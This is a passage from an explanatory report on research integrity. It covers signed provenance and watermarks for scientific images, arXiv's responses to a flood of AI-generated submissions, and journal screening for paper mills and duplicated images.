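Jones interviewed nine publishers, researchers, technologists and microscope-company staff about using the same method for research images. Software on a microscope would join each image to its settings, hash the result and sign the hash automatically. The private key would stay on the instrument, hidden even from its users.

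The biologist who took the image would then prepare it for publication, and each step could preserve or break the record.

| Step | In software that supports Content Credentials | In other software |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping | The program records the crop and lists the original as an "ingredient" | The hash no longer matches, or the record disappears |
| Changing the contrast | The program records the change but not the reason for it | The same |
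| Combining panels into a figure | The program lists every panel as an ingredient | The figure has no record of its panels |
| Exporting or uploading | The program signs the new file | The record may disappear |

When a biologist adds a source file to a figure, the editing program checks the file's provenance record and stores the result. Later readers can see that result but usually can't repeat the check, because the finished figure doesn't contain the original file. They also can't tell from the record whether an adjustment was legitimate or misleading. For example, increasing the contrast might make a faint band easier to see, or it might hide a band that contradicts the paper.

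If the biologist crops the image in an ordinary program and then opens it in one that supports Content Credentials, the second program signs the cropped image. C2PA says that the signer implicitly vouches for the crop. That may be good enough for a newspaper whose editors sign its photographs, but it's less useful in science, where the author under suspicion may be the person running the editing software.

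Provenance records also disappear by accident. A post on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen (March 2025) recommended Content Credentials and invited readers to test the picture at the top, but the blog's publishing system had stripped out the picture's record. Photoshop can preserve a record only if the user turns the feature on, according to *Forensic Tools for Content Provenance*, guidance from the US Office of Research Integrity.

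Jones's proposal avoids most of these breaks. The author keeps the signed original untouched and sends it to the journal with the finished figure. The editor verifies the original and judges whether the author has adequately explained any differences. This takes an editor's time, but it works no matter how many programs the figure has passed through, so it seems to suit research better than an unbroken chain of signed edits.

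Cytiva already offers free software, *Image integrity checker*, that reads hashes embedded in files from two of its lines of imagers, which laboratories use for western blots. Authors can attach the software's report to a manuscript. Cytiva doesn't guarantee the result if the user has analysed the image in software other than the program it recommends.

### Watermarks mark generated images

Content Credentials can also label AI output, but a screenshot or careless upload can remove the label along with the rest of the record. Generators therefore increasingly add a watermark, a pattern in the pixels that people can't see but matching software can find. The best-known, Google DeepMind's SynthID, usually survives cropping, heavy compression and screenshots because it is part of the picture, according to ORI. It provides much less information than a signed record, since it mainly shows that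 a supported AI model produced or processed the image.

A signature from a microscope is evidence that an image is real, while a watermark is evidence that it is synthetic. The absence of a watermark is only weak evidence that an image is real, because generators outside the scheme don't add one. Young and colleagues report that skilled attackers can also remove watermarks, so watermarks are better at catching careless people than determined ones.

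A correct watermark can still mislead. If a researcher uses an AI tool to remove a speck of dust from a genuine photograph, a simple checker might report only that AI was involved, and opponents in a dispute could then call the whole picture fake. Young and colleagues want checking tools to show which part of a picture changed and, where possible, a small copy of the original. Such tools would have helped with the AI-processed film that won Nikon's microscopy contest.

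Young and colleagues also examined how signed records, watermarks and fingerprints that match similar images could work together. A watermark can carry a reference number that leads to a stored copy of a missing manifest. Young and colleagues listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get after various attacks and errors. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in all 20 the hash in a signed manifest matched the file exactly. A watermark that survives a screenshot can therefore lead to the original record, but it can't prove that the screenshot matches the original.

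### Who uses them

By May 2026, SynthID had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. A year earlier the total was about 10 billion pieces of content, PPC Land reported. OpenAI adopted SynthID for images in May 2026. OpenAI added audio in July and extended its provenance work to text in the European Union in October, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). OpenAI's public checker looks only for OpenAI's own signals, so it can miss an image from another company's generator.

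New laws are one reason for the growth. Since 2 August 2026 the EU has required labels on AI-generated and AI-modified content, according to the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026). From 2028 California will require manufacturers to include an option to add provenance data in new cameras and recorders sold there. It isn't obvious that this will cover laboratory instruments.

C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates in early 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* (2026). TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July (C2PA, 2026). Leica, Canon, Nikon and Sony have sold cameras that can sign photographs, and Google's Pixel 10 phone can sign them too. In May 2026 Google said it would soon extend signing to video on its Pixel 8, 9 and 10 phones.

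Few pictures in circulation carry a record, though. Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%* (2026) ("5.8% of images carry C2PA provenance data") reports that the Japanese company Uravation analysed 31,734 results from its image-checking tool and found C2PA data in 5.8% of the images. Another 87.3% had no record of generation, capture or editing. People presumably submit pictures they already suspect, so the figures may not hold for images in general. The tool also judged images by their appearance. It gave a score of 70 or more, its "highly likely" range, to only 39.9% of the images whose records showed AI generation, so a checker can evidently learn more from a record, when one exists, than from the picture itself.

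Scientists have hardly started using signed provenance records. Apart from Cytiva's imagers, the closest example is ZEISS microscope software that, according to Quality Magazine, logs who did what and electronically signs measurement results. The results go into the customer's own database, where they are more useful to the company or laboratory than to an outside critic. Nikon makes both cameras and microscopes, but it presents its signing service as protection for news organisations and photographers.

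No DNA sequencer manufacturer, large data repository or journal appears to use signed data routinely. ORI advises researchers to ask journals whether their submission systems can verify provenance, which suggests that most cannot. Libraries and archives are also at an early stage. Their C2PA group was still raising awareness and collecting possible uses in April 2026, according to *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Murray and Sternfeld, 2026).

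After researchers questioned some western blots in its catalogue in May 2026, Thermo Fisher, which sells antibodies, began labelling them as either "raw-unedited" or possibly edited, and offered raw images where it had them, according to its *Antibody Validation Image Transparency*. The labels are not signed, so customers still have to take the company's word for them.

Tools for recording provenance have existed for years. A 2020 proposal, *Certifying Provenance of Scientific Datasets with Self-sovereign Identity and Verifiable Credentials*, tested digital certificates on a set of facial images. The researchers had assembled the set from Google Images and YouTube, so a certificate could show who compiled it but not whether the original clips were genuine. *Scrybe* (2021), a prototype for clinical trials, hashes every change to the data. The researcher signs the entry, and a second participant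 signs and time-stamps the block of entries that contains it. Such a log would hold a dated trace of somebody pasting in dozens of near-identical patients, as in the ivermectin file, but it might not reveal invented patients typed in one by one over several months.

Manufacturers are waiting for a common standard. One microscope-company representative told Jones that 10 or 15 years of community initiatives had produced no standards, and that the company wanted guidelines before investing. Without instruments that sign their images, journals have little reason to build signature checks. STM was exploring a pilot in early 2025, according to The Scholarly Kitchen. A year later, STM advertised a webinar on a more basic problem, the missing microscope metadata that often prevents investigators from verifying images.

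### What a missing record means

As long as most genuine scientific images have no signed record, a missing record is almost no evidence that an image is fake. Suppose no fake carries a valid record, and a reader thinks a disputed image has a 30% chance of being fake, or odds of 3 to 7. If a share *s* of genuine images carries a record, finding that this image has none multiplies those odds by 1 ÷ (1 − *s*), which is close to 1 when *s* is small.

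| Share of genuine images with a signed record | Chance that an image without one is fake, starting from 30% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 31% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 98% |

At today's levels of adoption, a reader learns nothing useful from a missing provenance record. At 90% adoption, a missing record would be a serious warning, although nearly one in five images without one would still be genuine. Journals could reach that level for a single technique, such as western blots, long before science as a whole did.

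C2PA answers "Maybe" when its own material asks whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, and says it doesn't want a two-tier system. ORI goes further and suggests that a missing record should prompt scepticism and extra scrutiny. That is sensible for files from an instrument that always signs them, but applying it to everyone now would mostly burden honest researchers who use ordinary equipment.

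### What a valid record means

A valid record shows which device signed a file, but it can't show that the experiment was honest. A camera will correctly sign a video of a sample hanging from a thread. Jones points out that a researcher can also publish the one good image out of many, or make false claims about the stain or antibody used on the sample. A senior researcher told him that a published western blot is often one that somebody spent three months trying to get, rather than the typical result.

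Provenance records would also have failed to expose most of the damaging material in the disputes described earlier. The videos of floating LK-99 from Wuhan showed real objects, and signatures would only have made them more persuasive. Surgisphere's hospital records and the MIT student's company data did not have to come from an instrument that could sign them. Signed originals would have helped most where software altered a picture, as in the clinical image that NEJM withdrew, because the journal could have compared the altered image with the original.

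A signature is only as secure as its private key. Young and colleagues trust records from well-run data centres most, largely because the administrators there want the signing service to work. They conclude that an ordinary offline camera can't give high confidence unless its hardware includes a secure enclave, a protected area that isolates the key and the signing process from the rest of the device. The problem is probably worse in a laboratory, because the person with the best reason to fake an image may also control the computer attached to the microscope.

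Nikon announced in 2024 that its Z6 III camera would support Content Credentials. According to the encyclopaedia article *Content Credentials*, someone discovered the following year that the camera's software could put a valid signature on a partly inauthentic image, and Nikon revoked the certificates. Revoking them protects later viewers but presumably also casts doubt on genuine photographs signed with them. Newer versions of the standard grade certificates by how secure the signing device is, so a checking program could warn viewers when a certificate has a low grade.

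Signed video could still help an honest laboratory in the first days of a dispute. If the laboratory films a surprising result with a phone that signs its recordings, sceptics will find it harder to dismiss the clip as AI-generated. The laboratory would also have to share the original file, since social media platforms may strip the provenance record from the posted clip. Critics could then argue about the physics of the sample instead of the origin of the video.

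### Privacy, cost and poorer laboratories

A record of where a file came from can also expose the person who made it. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A film-maker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, but her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. A technician who leaks images to expose fraud in a laboratory could face the same risk.

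The core C2PA standard doesn't require a person's identity, and users can remove some details, but information about an instrument can still identify its owner. Jones suggests that a certificate might include the instrument's model and location, which would let an editor check an author's account. The same details could reveal the laboratory to peer reviewers who aren't supposed to know who wrote the paper.

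C2PA charges no royalties, so the main costs would be new or updated instruments, changes to publishers' software and staff to run the lists of trusted certificates. Microscopes can stay in use for many years, and manufacturers may not be able to update the older ones. Some researchers build their own instruments, read analogue dials or write measurements in notebooks. Jones warns that if journals required signed images, they might shut out researchers at poorer institutions.

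His fallback is a repository that certifies images when researchers upload them. Such a certificate can show that the file existed by a certain date and hasn't changed since, but not that the image came from a microscope. This would be cheap and would rule out pictures made later to answer critics. It wouldn't protect against a fake made before uploading, so journals would need to display the two kinds of certificate differently.

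### Should science authenticate real evidence or hunt for fakes?

Several people now argue that science should put more effort into proving that real evidence is genuine. The Scholarly Kitchen describes detection as an arms race and argues that a chain of linked records is much harder to fake than one image. Jinjin Gu, who studies image fraud, told Times Higher Education that academics should aim for "positive authentication and provenance". Li wants researchers to take the origin of images as seriously as they already take the origin of data.

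Journalism is moving the same way. Kodera (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* ("AI disinformation spreading in Ukraine"), reports from a provenance summit in Tokyo that C2PA, which people first expected to expose fakes, is becoming mainly a way to prove that real footage is real. Young and colleagues write that the priority must be "certifying reality itself".

The case for provenance records is strongest where detectors perform poorly, as with generated blots, because a signature check doesn't depend on how realistic a fake looks. Relying on them also puts the burden of proof on the person who has the original file, rather than requiring an outsider to prove forgery from a compressed picture.

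Critics doubt that people will use provenance records well. Footen, Silverman and Michael (2026), in *Why Content Provenance Won't Solve the Trust Problem*, accept that provenance improves accountability but argue that it can't settle what people should believe. An episode from 2023 supports the critics. Adobe faced criticism for selling AI-generated pictures of attacks in Gaza and Israel. The files' Content Credentials identified them as AI-generated, but according to The Scholarly Kitchen, nobody knew about the records or thought to look.

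Another objection is that authentication protects the wrong evidence. The senior researcher who spoke to Jones thought it daft to judge a paper's claims by its blots, since the chosen image was never representative. But the researcher also thought a faked image could reveal generally poor practice in a laboratory, so checking images would still be worthwhile. Still, a journal that spent its whole integrity budget on signed images would do little about invented patients or selective reporting.

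Authentication can't replace checking for fakes while nearly all evidence is unsigned. Jones proposes certification to supplement editors' checks. Journals could begin with blots, since Cytiva already has software for them and forged blot images are a known problem.

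## What can preprint servers do about the flood?

Laboratories hardly ever sign their data, so the first people who could stop a fabricated paper are often the moderators of a preprint server. Their job has never included judging whether results are true, and they now have far more papers to look at. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports submissions to arXiv, the largest server, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science. Monthly submissions doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two, to 40,363 in September 2026. That last month's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

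### How a server screens a paper

Screening is a quick check that a submission is research and belongs on the server. arXiv's moderators are volunteers, usually with a PhD in the subject. Before a paper goes public, they check that it is in the right category, has proper sections and references, and would interest people in the field. They can decline a paper that contains plagiarised or falsified material, but they don't ask for data or repeat calculations.

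Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv in 1991, told Singh (2025) that moderation is less "peer review" than "career review". A moderator skimming ten to fifteen abstracts a day could usually tell when an author had not engaged with the field, as with papers announcing that Einstein was wrong. This worked because hardly anyone could write like a physicist without having trained as one.

Language models have broken that connection. Ginsparg said that the abstract and individual paragraphs of an AI-written paper can look reasonable. Readers notice the problems only when they follow the argument and find that steps are missing, or that the conclusion doesn't address the grand claim in the introduction. His son once asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. Within five minutes they had a professional-looking paper with figures and references but no technical content, and the chatbot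 was directing them to arXiv.

### What arXiv has changed

arXiv began with the kinds of paper that are easiest to generate. Since 31 October 2025 its computer-science section has accepted review articles, which survey existing work, and position papers, which argue for a view, only if a journal or conference has already accepted them after peer review. 404 Media quoted arXiv's complaint that low-effort submissions were "little more than annotated bibliographies".

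arXiv next tightened its rules for new authors. Until January 2026 a first-time author needed only an email address from a university or similar institution. Since 21 January newcomers have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, according to the science reporter Nicola Jones (2026). Endorsers must have written several recent papers in the area. They should know the person or see the paper, but arXiv doesn't expect them to verify the work. In mathematics, authors may still qualify automatically if they have an institutional address and have registered as an author of a paper that a colleague submitted, according to *Math Endorsement*. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told Jones that the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish.

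In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, then chair of arXiv's computing section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as hallucinated references or a chatbot's leftover note telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Dietterich reasoned that if the authors didn't check the output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". After the ban, authors would have to get any further paper accepted by a peer-reviewed venue before submitting it to arXiv.

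By July arXiv was describing the rule in milder terms. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, that only some of them must submit peer-reviewed work, and that there is typically no further restriction after three such papers. Co-authors who agreed to appear on a paper share responsibility for it. If the paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves it to the collaboration to find and discipline the person who posted it.

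arXiv's broadest measure, in effect since 1 October 2026, limits each person to two new papers per calendar month in any subject. 闻乐 (2026) reports for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that a rejected paper still counts towards the cap, because a moderator had to spend time on it. A 2024 limit of three active submissions at a time also remains. Revised versions of posted papers don't count towards the cap, though after the fifth version authors can post only one a week. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

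| Month | Submissions to arXiv | Measures introduced since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 20,569 | |
| September 2025 | about 26,000 | none of the four |
| March 2026 | over 30,000 | peer review first for some computer-science papers; endorsement of new authors |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | one-year ban |
| October 2026 | 42,152 | two submissions a month |

October's submission total was a record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). It was 4.4% above September's, while the average monthly rise over the previous year was about 3.7%, so the cap had no obvious effect on the total. One month is little evidence, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap. The cap could also help moderators without reducing the total much, if it keeps out the papers that take up most of their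 time.

These numbers make the endorsement rule harder to defend. In October 2025 Ginsparg told Singh that the surge came mainly from new submitters. In January arXiv made it harder for them to join, yet the monthly total rose by about a third between March and September. Either newcomers easily found endorsers or much of the growth now comes from people already on arXiv. The second explanation would fit a statement Dietterich made when arXiv introduced the cap, in which he blamed a relatively small proportion of authors who submit many low-quality papers (quoted in Gault, 2026).

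### How much gets through

Zhao and colleagues produced the best measurement of arXiv's screening by checking references for works that don't exist. The team, which included Ginsparg, examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, the team estimates that 78.8% of hallucinated references passed moderation.

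If both figures cover the same period, rejected manuscripts contained only about 6% of all references but 21% of the hallucinated ones. Moderators were therefore much better than chance at picking out papers with hallucinated references, although most such papers got past them. They did this without looking for hallucinated references, because the faults they rejected papers for tend to occur in the same manuscripts.

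The estimate measures careless use of AI. A paper with invented results and a carefully checked reference list would presumably pass more often. The data end before arXiv introduced any of its four measures, so they are a useful baseline for judging whether the measures help.

Preprint servers could check every reference automatically, and Zhao and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about new tools for this. But in one comparison, the checker that caught the most bad references also flagged half of the good ones, so a person would have to confirm each flagged reference. At arXiv's scale, even a small share of false alarms would create a lot of work.

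None of the four measures would have stopped the preprint by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, the MIT student whose company experiment was apparently invented. The preprint was a single polished economics paper, and Toner-Rodgers had an MIT address and eminent mentors who could have endorsed him.

### What text detectors can add

A text detector is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage, typically from how predictable the wording is. Ginsparg has been building prototypes that use features such as text density, the use of common words like "the" and "of", and traces of machine translation. He told Singh that he wants filters that pick out the papers a person should read more closely, rather than a blunt AI detector.

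arXiv already uses an algorithm to identify suspect papers. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the number of submissions held back for review has grown even faster than the number rejected. Plenty of tools exist, he said, but arXiv has to test them and build them into its system, and they soon go out of date as AI improves and authors adapt.

Detectors are most likely to cause trouble for honest authors who use AI to improve their English, many of whom are not native speakers. arXiv allows this use of AI if authors disclose it. Detectors may also flag authors who write plain, conventional English without AI, because their wording is predictable too.

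Even a perfect detector of AI use would be a poor way to identify worthless papers. Suppose arXiv receives 40,000 submissions in a month, 5% are worthless papers written by AI, and 40% of the rest are sound papers polished with AI. The detector would correctly flag 2,000 worthless papers and 15,200 sound ones, so only about 12% of the flagged papers would be worthless. These percentages are invented, but the same problem arises whenever honest use of AI is common.

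Honest use of language models is probably common. Gizmodo describes an analysis Ginsparg worked on, in which scientists who showed signs of using them posted 33% more papers than those who did not. Some of the apparent users may already have been more productive. According to the analysis, complex language is also becoming an unreliable sign of merit.

A detector is more useful when a server combines its score with other clues. A high score alone justifies very little, but a high score on a first-time author's paper with several references that no database contains would justify a careful reading.

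### Other servers

bioRxiv and medRxiv, the servers for biology and medicine, also screen without peer review. bioRxiv usually posts papers within about two days. medRxiv typically takes four or five, because its papers can affect people's health and it checks them more closely. It asks authors for statements about ethical approval, for example, and for the registration number of any clinical trial. A moderator or sceptical reader can look up that number, so an invented trial needs at least a false entry in a public registry or a lie that is easy to expose.

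In the audit by Zhao and colleagues, bioRxiv had a lower rate of hallucinated references than arXiv, and the social-science server SSRN had a much higher one. This doesn't show that bioRxiv screens better, because social scientists and computer scientists seem to use language models more than biologists, and authors with little publishing experience, who account for many of the bad references, may prefer some servers to others. The audit didn't cover medRxiv, PsyArXiv or SocArXiv.

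PsyArXiv, for psychology, and SocArXiv, for the social sciences, run on software from the Center for Open Science, an American non-profit, but each has its own moderators. SocArXiv's *Moderation Policy* (2025) requires scholarly work in a suitable field, correctly identified authors and the legal right to share the paper. Its moderators don't review the quality of the research. They also rarely approve withdrawals, which keeps a public record of what people claimed but means a bad paper can stay up when its author no longer supports it.

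SocArXiv accepted 355 new papers in the 30 days to 16 February 2026, 37% above its 2025 pace, while rejecting a larger share of submissions than before. Weeks later it published an AI policy. In the passage quoted by Price (2026), SocArXiv says it wants to keep out fraudulent research, reduce the volume of AI-generated content and encourage honest disclosure. It is happy for the rest to go to other servers such as aiXiv, which accepts papers produced by language models. This could work well for people who openly use AI to write whole papers, but someone passing off invented results as real has no reason to use such a server.

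The Center for Open Science also ran OSF Preprints, a server for papers on any subject, but closed it to new papers in 2025. A general server is probably the hardest kind to moderate, because Ginsparg's one-look method relies on knowing a field's authors and arguments, and nobody knows those for every field. The closure also left fewer places for work that doesn't fit a specialist server.

Small servers can be overwhelmed too. engrXiv (2025), an engineering server, reports receiving a wave of papers that sounded plausibly technical but made little sense. Its volunteers declined roughly half of all submissions in 2025. The server depends on institutions that each contribute $500 a year, so it can hardly afford to hire enough people to screen submissions.

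### Do bans and caps hit the right people?

The one-year ban can catch only authors who leave obvious traces, such as chatbot remarks or invented references. Authors who remove these avoid the ban even if their results are false. Recent models also invent references much less often than older ones, so these traces may become rarer even if fabrication does not.

Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud at the Free University of Berlin, still welcomed the ban. She told Times Higher Education that it was aimed mainly at paper mills, and that research integrity has many rules but few ways to enforce them. Mills work in bulk, so they may well be careless. Joint responsibility could also help, because a co-author who risks a year's suspension has good reason to read the manuscript.

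Reese Richardson, who has measured the growth of paper mills, doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban. In the same article he points out that thousands of manuscripts a year contain hallucinated references, and that staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursue only a few cases, the risk of punishment may be too low to change anyone's behaviour. He seems right about mill customers who need a single paper and don't plan to return. Established researchers have more to lose, so even occasional bans might make them check their references.

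Bans also work only if people can't easily come back under another name, and some fabricated papers list authors who don't exist or never agreed to be named. The endorsement rule makes returning harder because a new identity now needs a real researcher to vouch for it, so the two measures probably work better together.

Requiring endorsement makes it harder for outsiders to post. A retired engineer or a researcher at a little-known institution may have a sound paper and know nobody on arXiv. arXiv advises such people to contact researchers whose work they cite, and notes that anyone without an endorsement can still submit to a journal or post on their own website. Researchers who now get many such requests may ignore them all. But the old rule also shut out people without an institutional address, and let in anyone who had kept an alumni account. The new rule at least requires somebody in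 the field to have looked at the person or the paper.

Avasthi (2026) makes the fullest case against the cap, arguing that it punishes the wrong people. A laboratory may finish three papers at once after two years of work, and a student may want to post several thesis chapters together. Avasthi writes that if only a small share of authors cause the trouble, arXiv should deal with them. Submissions to arXiv's artificial-intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years while those to other categories about doubled, but the cap applies to every category.

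The cap is also easy to get around, because it counts papers only against the person who submits them. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting, and arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate. Avasthi points out that paper mills can do the same. Because they sell authorship, they have a new customer to name as submitter for almost every paper.

arXiv's main defence is fairness. Moderators used to limit unusually prolific submitters at their own discretion, and a single rule for everyone is at least predictable. Dietterich adds that the flood is already unfair to careful authors, whose papers can wait days or weeks. The cap allows 24 papers a year, more than most researchers write, so it mainly hurts those who finish several at once. A yearly limit of 24 would spare them and restrain the most prolific submitters just as much, though moderators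 would have to cope with more sudden bursts.

Critics also disagree with arXiv about what a server is for. Avasthi wants researchers to share small and unfinished results, and objects to arXiv treating thin or narrow papers as part of the problem. Richardson understands arXiv's difficult position. Its stated mission is to share research quickly and freely, but in computer science, having a paper on arXiv has become an achievement in itself, which attracts people who want the credit without the work.

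Both Avasthi and ScienceAlert suggest that more AI may be the remedy. Avasthi would fast-track papers that link their claims to raw data, code and records of what AI tools did, and would use software to check whether the statistics can be recomputed from the data. This would reward honest authors for something they can often do with little effort. It would work less well against determined fraud, because language models can already invent datasets that pass many statistical checks, and it would slow down honest researchers whose data are confidential.

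### The cost of delay in a live dispute

Outside specialists can check a disputed paper only if it is public. The LK-99 preprints gave physicists figures to criticise and laboratories a recipe to try within days. If moderators had held the preprints for several weeks, the claim might still have spread through videos and press reports, leaving specialists with much less to examine.

Submission limits can also delay critics. A group that has used both of its October submissions by the 3rd can't post a failed replication until November, unless a co-author has a submission left. A dispute could be over by then. The LK-99 claim was generally judged to have failed less than a month after the preprints appeared.

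The cap may also change what researchers choose to post. arXiv hopes it will encourage them to send only their strongest work, but a failed replication is often short, narrow and unexciting. An author allowed two submissions a month may save them for papers that do more for a career, even though few moderators would turn down a good failed replication of a famous claim. Counts of rejections would not include replications that were never submitted.

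Dietterich says the flood also causes delay, because low-quality papers hold up good ones for days or weeks. If so, a cap that shortens the queue could speed up a dispute overall. Comparing waiting times before and after October 2026 would show whether it does, but Avasthi complains that arXiv has set no criteria for lifting the cap.

Researchers can go elsewhere in the meantime. In 2020 James Watson took his doubts about the Surgisphere data to a statistician's blog, and an open letter followed within days. A blog post is quick, but a preprint is easier to cite and harder to lose. arXiv could exempt papers that test a specific preprint already on the server, since moderators could easily see what each one was responding to. Some authors would probably abuse the exemption, but a flood of pointless replications would be easier to recognise than one of plausible new claims.

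## What can journals do before and after publication?

Journals can ask more of authors than preprint servers can, because an author who wants a paper accepted has good reason to hand over data and answer questions. Large publishers also have more staff, and some now run integrity teams of more than 100 people, according to STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), which draws on interviews with 18 experts at 13 organisations. Publishers screen manuscripts at submission, during peer review and just before acceptance, and may investigate again after publication. STM is the publishers' own association, so its report is more reliable on what publishers do than on how well it works.

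### Checking who the authors are

More than 7,000 journals collect ORCID identifiers, permanent numbers that distinguish researchers with the same name. Some publishers also require an institutional email address. An ORCID number proves little by itself because anyone can register for one. A trust marker is stronger evidence because an organisation has confirmed a claim in the researcher's record, such as a job.

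STM's *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing* recommends trust markers and university logins, with other ways to verify people who have neither. Slides from ChronosHub list passport checks and video calls among the options. Much of this is still only planned. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Moving from identifier to identity for researchers* (2026) says that trust markers and identity documents need more research and testing, and there seems to be little published data on what identity checks have caught.

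Identity checks burden honest people with unusual careers. A retired researcher may have no university login, and a doctor at a small clinic may not want to send a publisher a passport scan. The checks probably work best against invented authors and paper mills that impersonate reviewers. They do little about a mill's customers, who are often real people with real jobs.

### Shared screening

When a paper mill sends one manuscript to several journals, an editor at one journal can't see the other submissions. The STM Integrity Hub lets publishers compare submissions without revealing confidential manuscripts. By May 2024, 12 publishers were using this check on 35,000 manuscripts a month, and about 1% were duplicates, according to Elsevier's *A community driven boost for research integrity*. Some of those roughly 350 a month probably came from impatient authors rather than mills. These authors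 also break the rules, but their research may be real.

The Hub has since added other tools that look for signs of paper mills. STM (2025) and STM (2026) give these figures:

| | September 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers using the Hub | more than 35 | more than 50 |
| Screening tools | 15 | 20 |
| Manuscripts screened each month | 125,000 | 200,000 |
| Suspected mill papers stopped each month | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
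| Share stopped | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The Hub's screening grew by 60%, but the number of papers it stopped did not change. Paper mills may have learned to avoid its tools, or its newer members may receive fewer mill papers. STM may also have reused an old number, since its June 2026 sheet still cites data from September 2025. If even 1% of the 200,000 manuscripts came from mills, the Hub would be stopping at most half of the mill papers. Publishers reject others with their own tools, so the total number stopped is larger.

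STM doesn't report how many of the 1,000 were honest papers. Publishers told STM's interviewers that they were still working on false positives, which create too much work for staff and presumably delay innocent authors.

Springer Nature automatically checks submissions for duplicates, irrelevant or retracted references and odd phrases, and a person verifies the results. It received over 3.1 million submissions in 2025 and published 539,000 research articles, according to Springer Nature's *Research Integrity*. These figures don't separate papers rejected for integrity reasons from those rejected for other reasons.

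Odd phrases are a useful sign of plagiarism because some authors replace ordinary terms with synonyms to get past plagiarism software. In October 2026 IOP Publishing retracted nearly 100 conference papers with such "tortured phrases", according to Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026). One paper discussed "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes", presumably meaning smart grids and smart homes. Language models can reword text without producing such phrases, so this sign will probably become rarer.

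Some publishers also screen for particular types of study. One of STM's interviewees described a sudden rise in weak papers based on the same kind of public dataset, much like the formulaic papers that used the American health survey NHANES. The publisher set out how authors must validate such analyses, and now rejects papers without peer review if they fall short. Honest authors have more work to do, but a good analysis would need most of it anyway.

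### Image screening

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) tested Imagetwin, a program that looks for reused images, at its 15 journals for a year from March 2023. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened to the 2,627 accepted manuscripts that ASM screened.

A specialist inspected every image the program flagged, then compared suspected duplicates by subtracting one from the other in Photoshop, which leaves solid black if the two are identical. These checks and ASM's older ones confirmed concerns about 410 manuscripts. In 248 of them, authors had duplicated an image or part of one. Another 125 had unacknowledged splices, and in 37 someone had enhanced only part of a picture.

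Most of the duplications had innocent explanations. Authors had forgotten to replace placeholder images, mislabelled folders or reused a control picture without saying so. Only 12 cases needed a decision by the journals' editors. ASM revoked its acceptance in six, because the authors could not explain the problem or supply the original data. In the other six, the authors repeated experiments or supplied results from replicates they had already run.

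Chaturvedi and colleagues put the duplication rate at 3.9% and conclude that it has not risen since a 2016 study found 3.8%. But they divided the 248 manuscripts with duplications by all 6,416 that ASM accepted, including thousands that the program never screened. Among the screened manuscripts the rate was 9.4%, so the comparison with 2016 depends heavily on which manuscripts are counted.

A typical duplication case took about 14 emails, and complicated ones took as many as 42. ASM held each paper until its authors had resolved the problem. But resolving a problem took staff an average of 1.5 hours before publication and up to 10 hours afterwards, and most authors were glad to hear about it early. ASM now screens manuscripts at the revision stage so that fewer authors have an acceptance withdrawn.

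Other publishers report similar gains. In a Wiley pilot, Imagetwin found more than three times as many image problems as human reviewers, according to Information Today Europe's *Wiley strengthens its research integrity efforts for images*, though the additional findings may include false alarms. *Publishing gold standard science*, a 2025 editorial in the Journal of Clinical Investigation (JCI), warns that such software raises false alarms, misses problems, and needs a lot of human work.

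Imagetwin could not check graphs or line drawings during ASM's pilot, so it would have missed invented numbers in a chart. Programs like it are also much better at finding reused images than generated ones.

### Uncropped images and raw data

When a journal asks for original files, a forger has to fake those as well as the published figure. Some publishers ask for the uncropped image of every cropped western blot and withdraw the manuscript if the authors can't supply it. Others ask only after acceptance and publish the uncropped images as a supplement. JCI requires every individual value behind a graph at first submission, which lets reviewers look for impossible averages or copied rows.

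Such rules can hurt honest laboratories. A group that has lost an old hard drive may have to repeat an experiment or give up the paper, and researchers often can't share patient records freely.

Journals also often fail to enforce their data rules. Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘weak’ enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* (2026) reports on a PLOS Medicine paper arguing that few authors comply and that journals hardly ever check. Two PLOS Medicine editors, Lumbard and Routledge (2025), had already called open data a frontline defence against fraud in *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools*. Timing may explain much of the problem, because most teams shared patient-level data when *Anaesthesia* asked for it before deciding whether to publish their trials.

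### Rules on AI-generated figures

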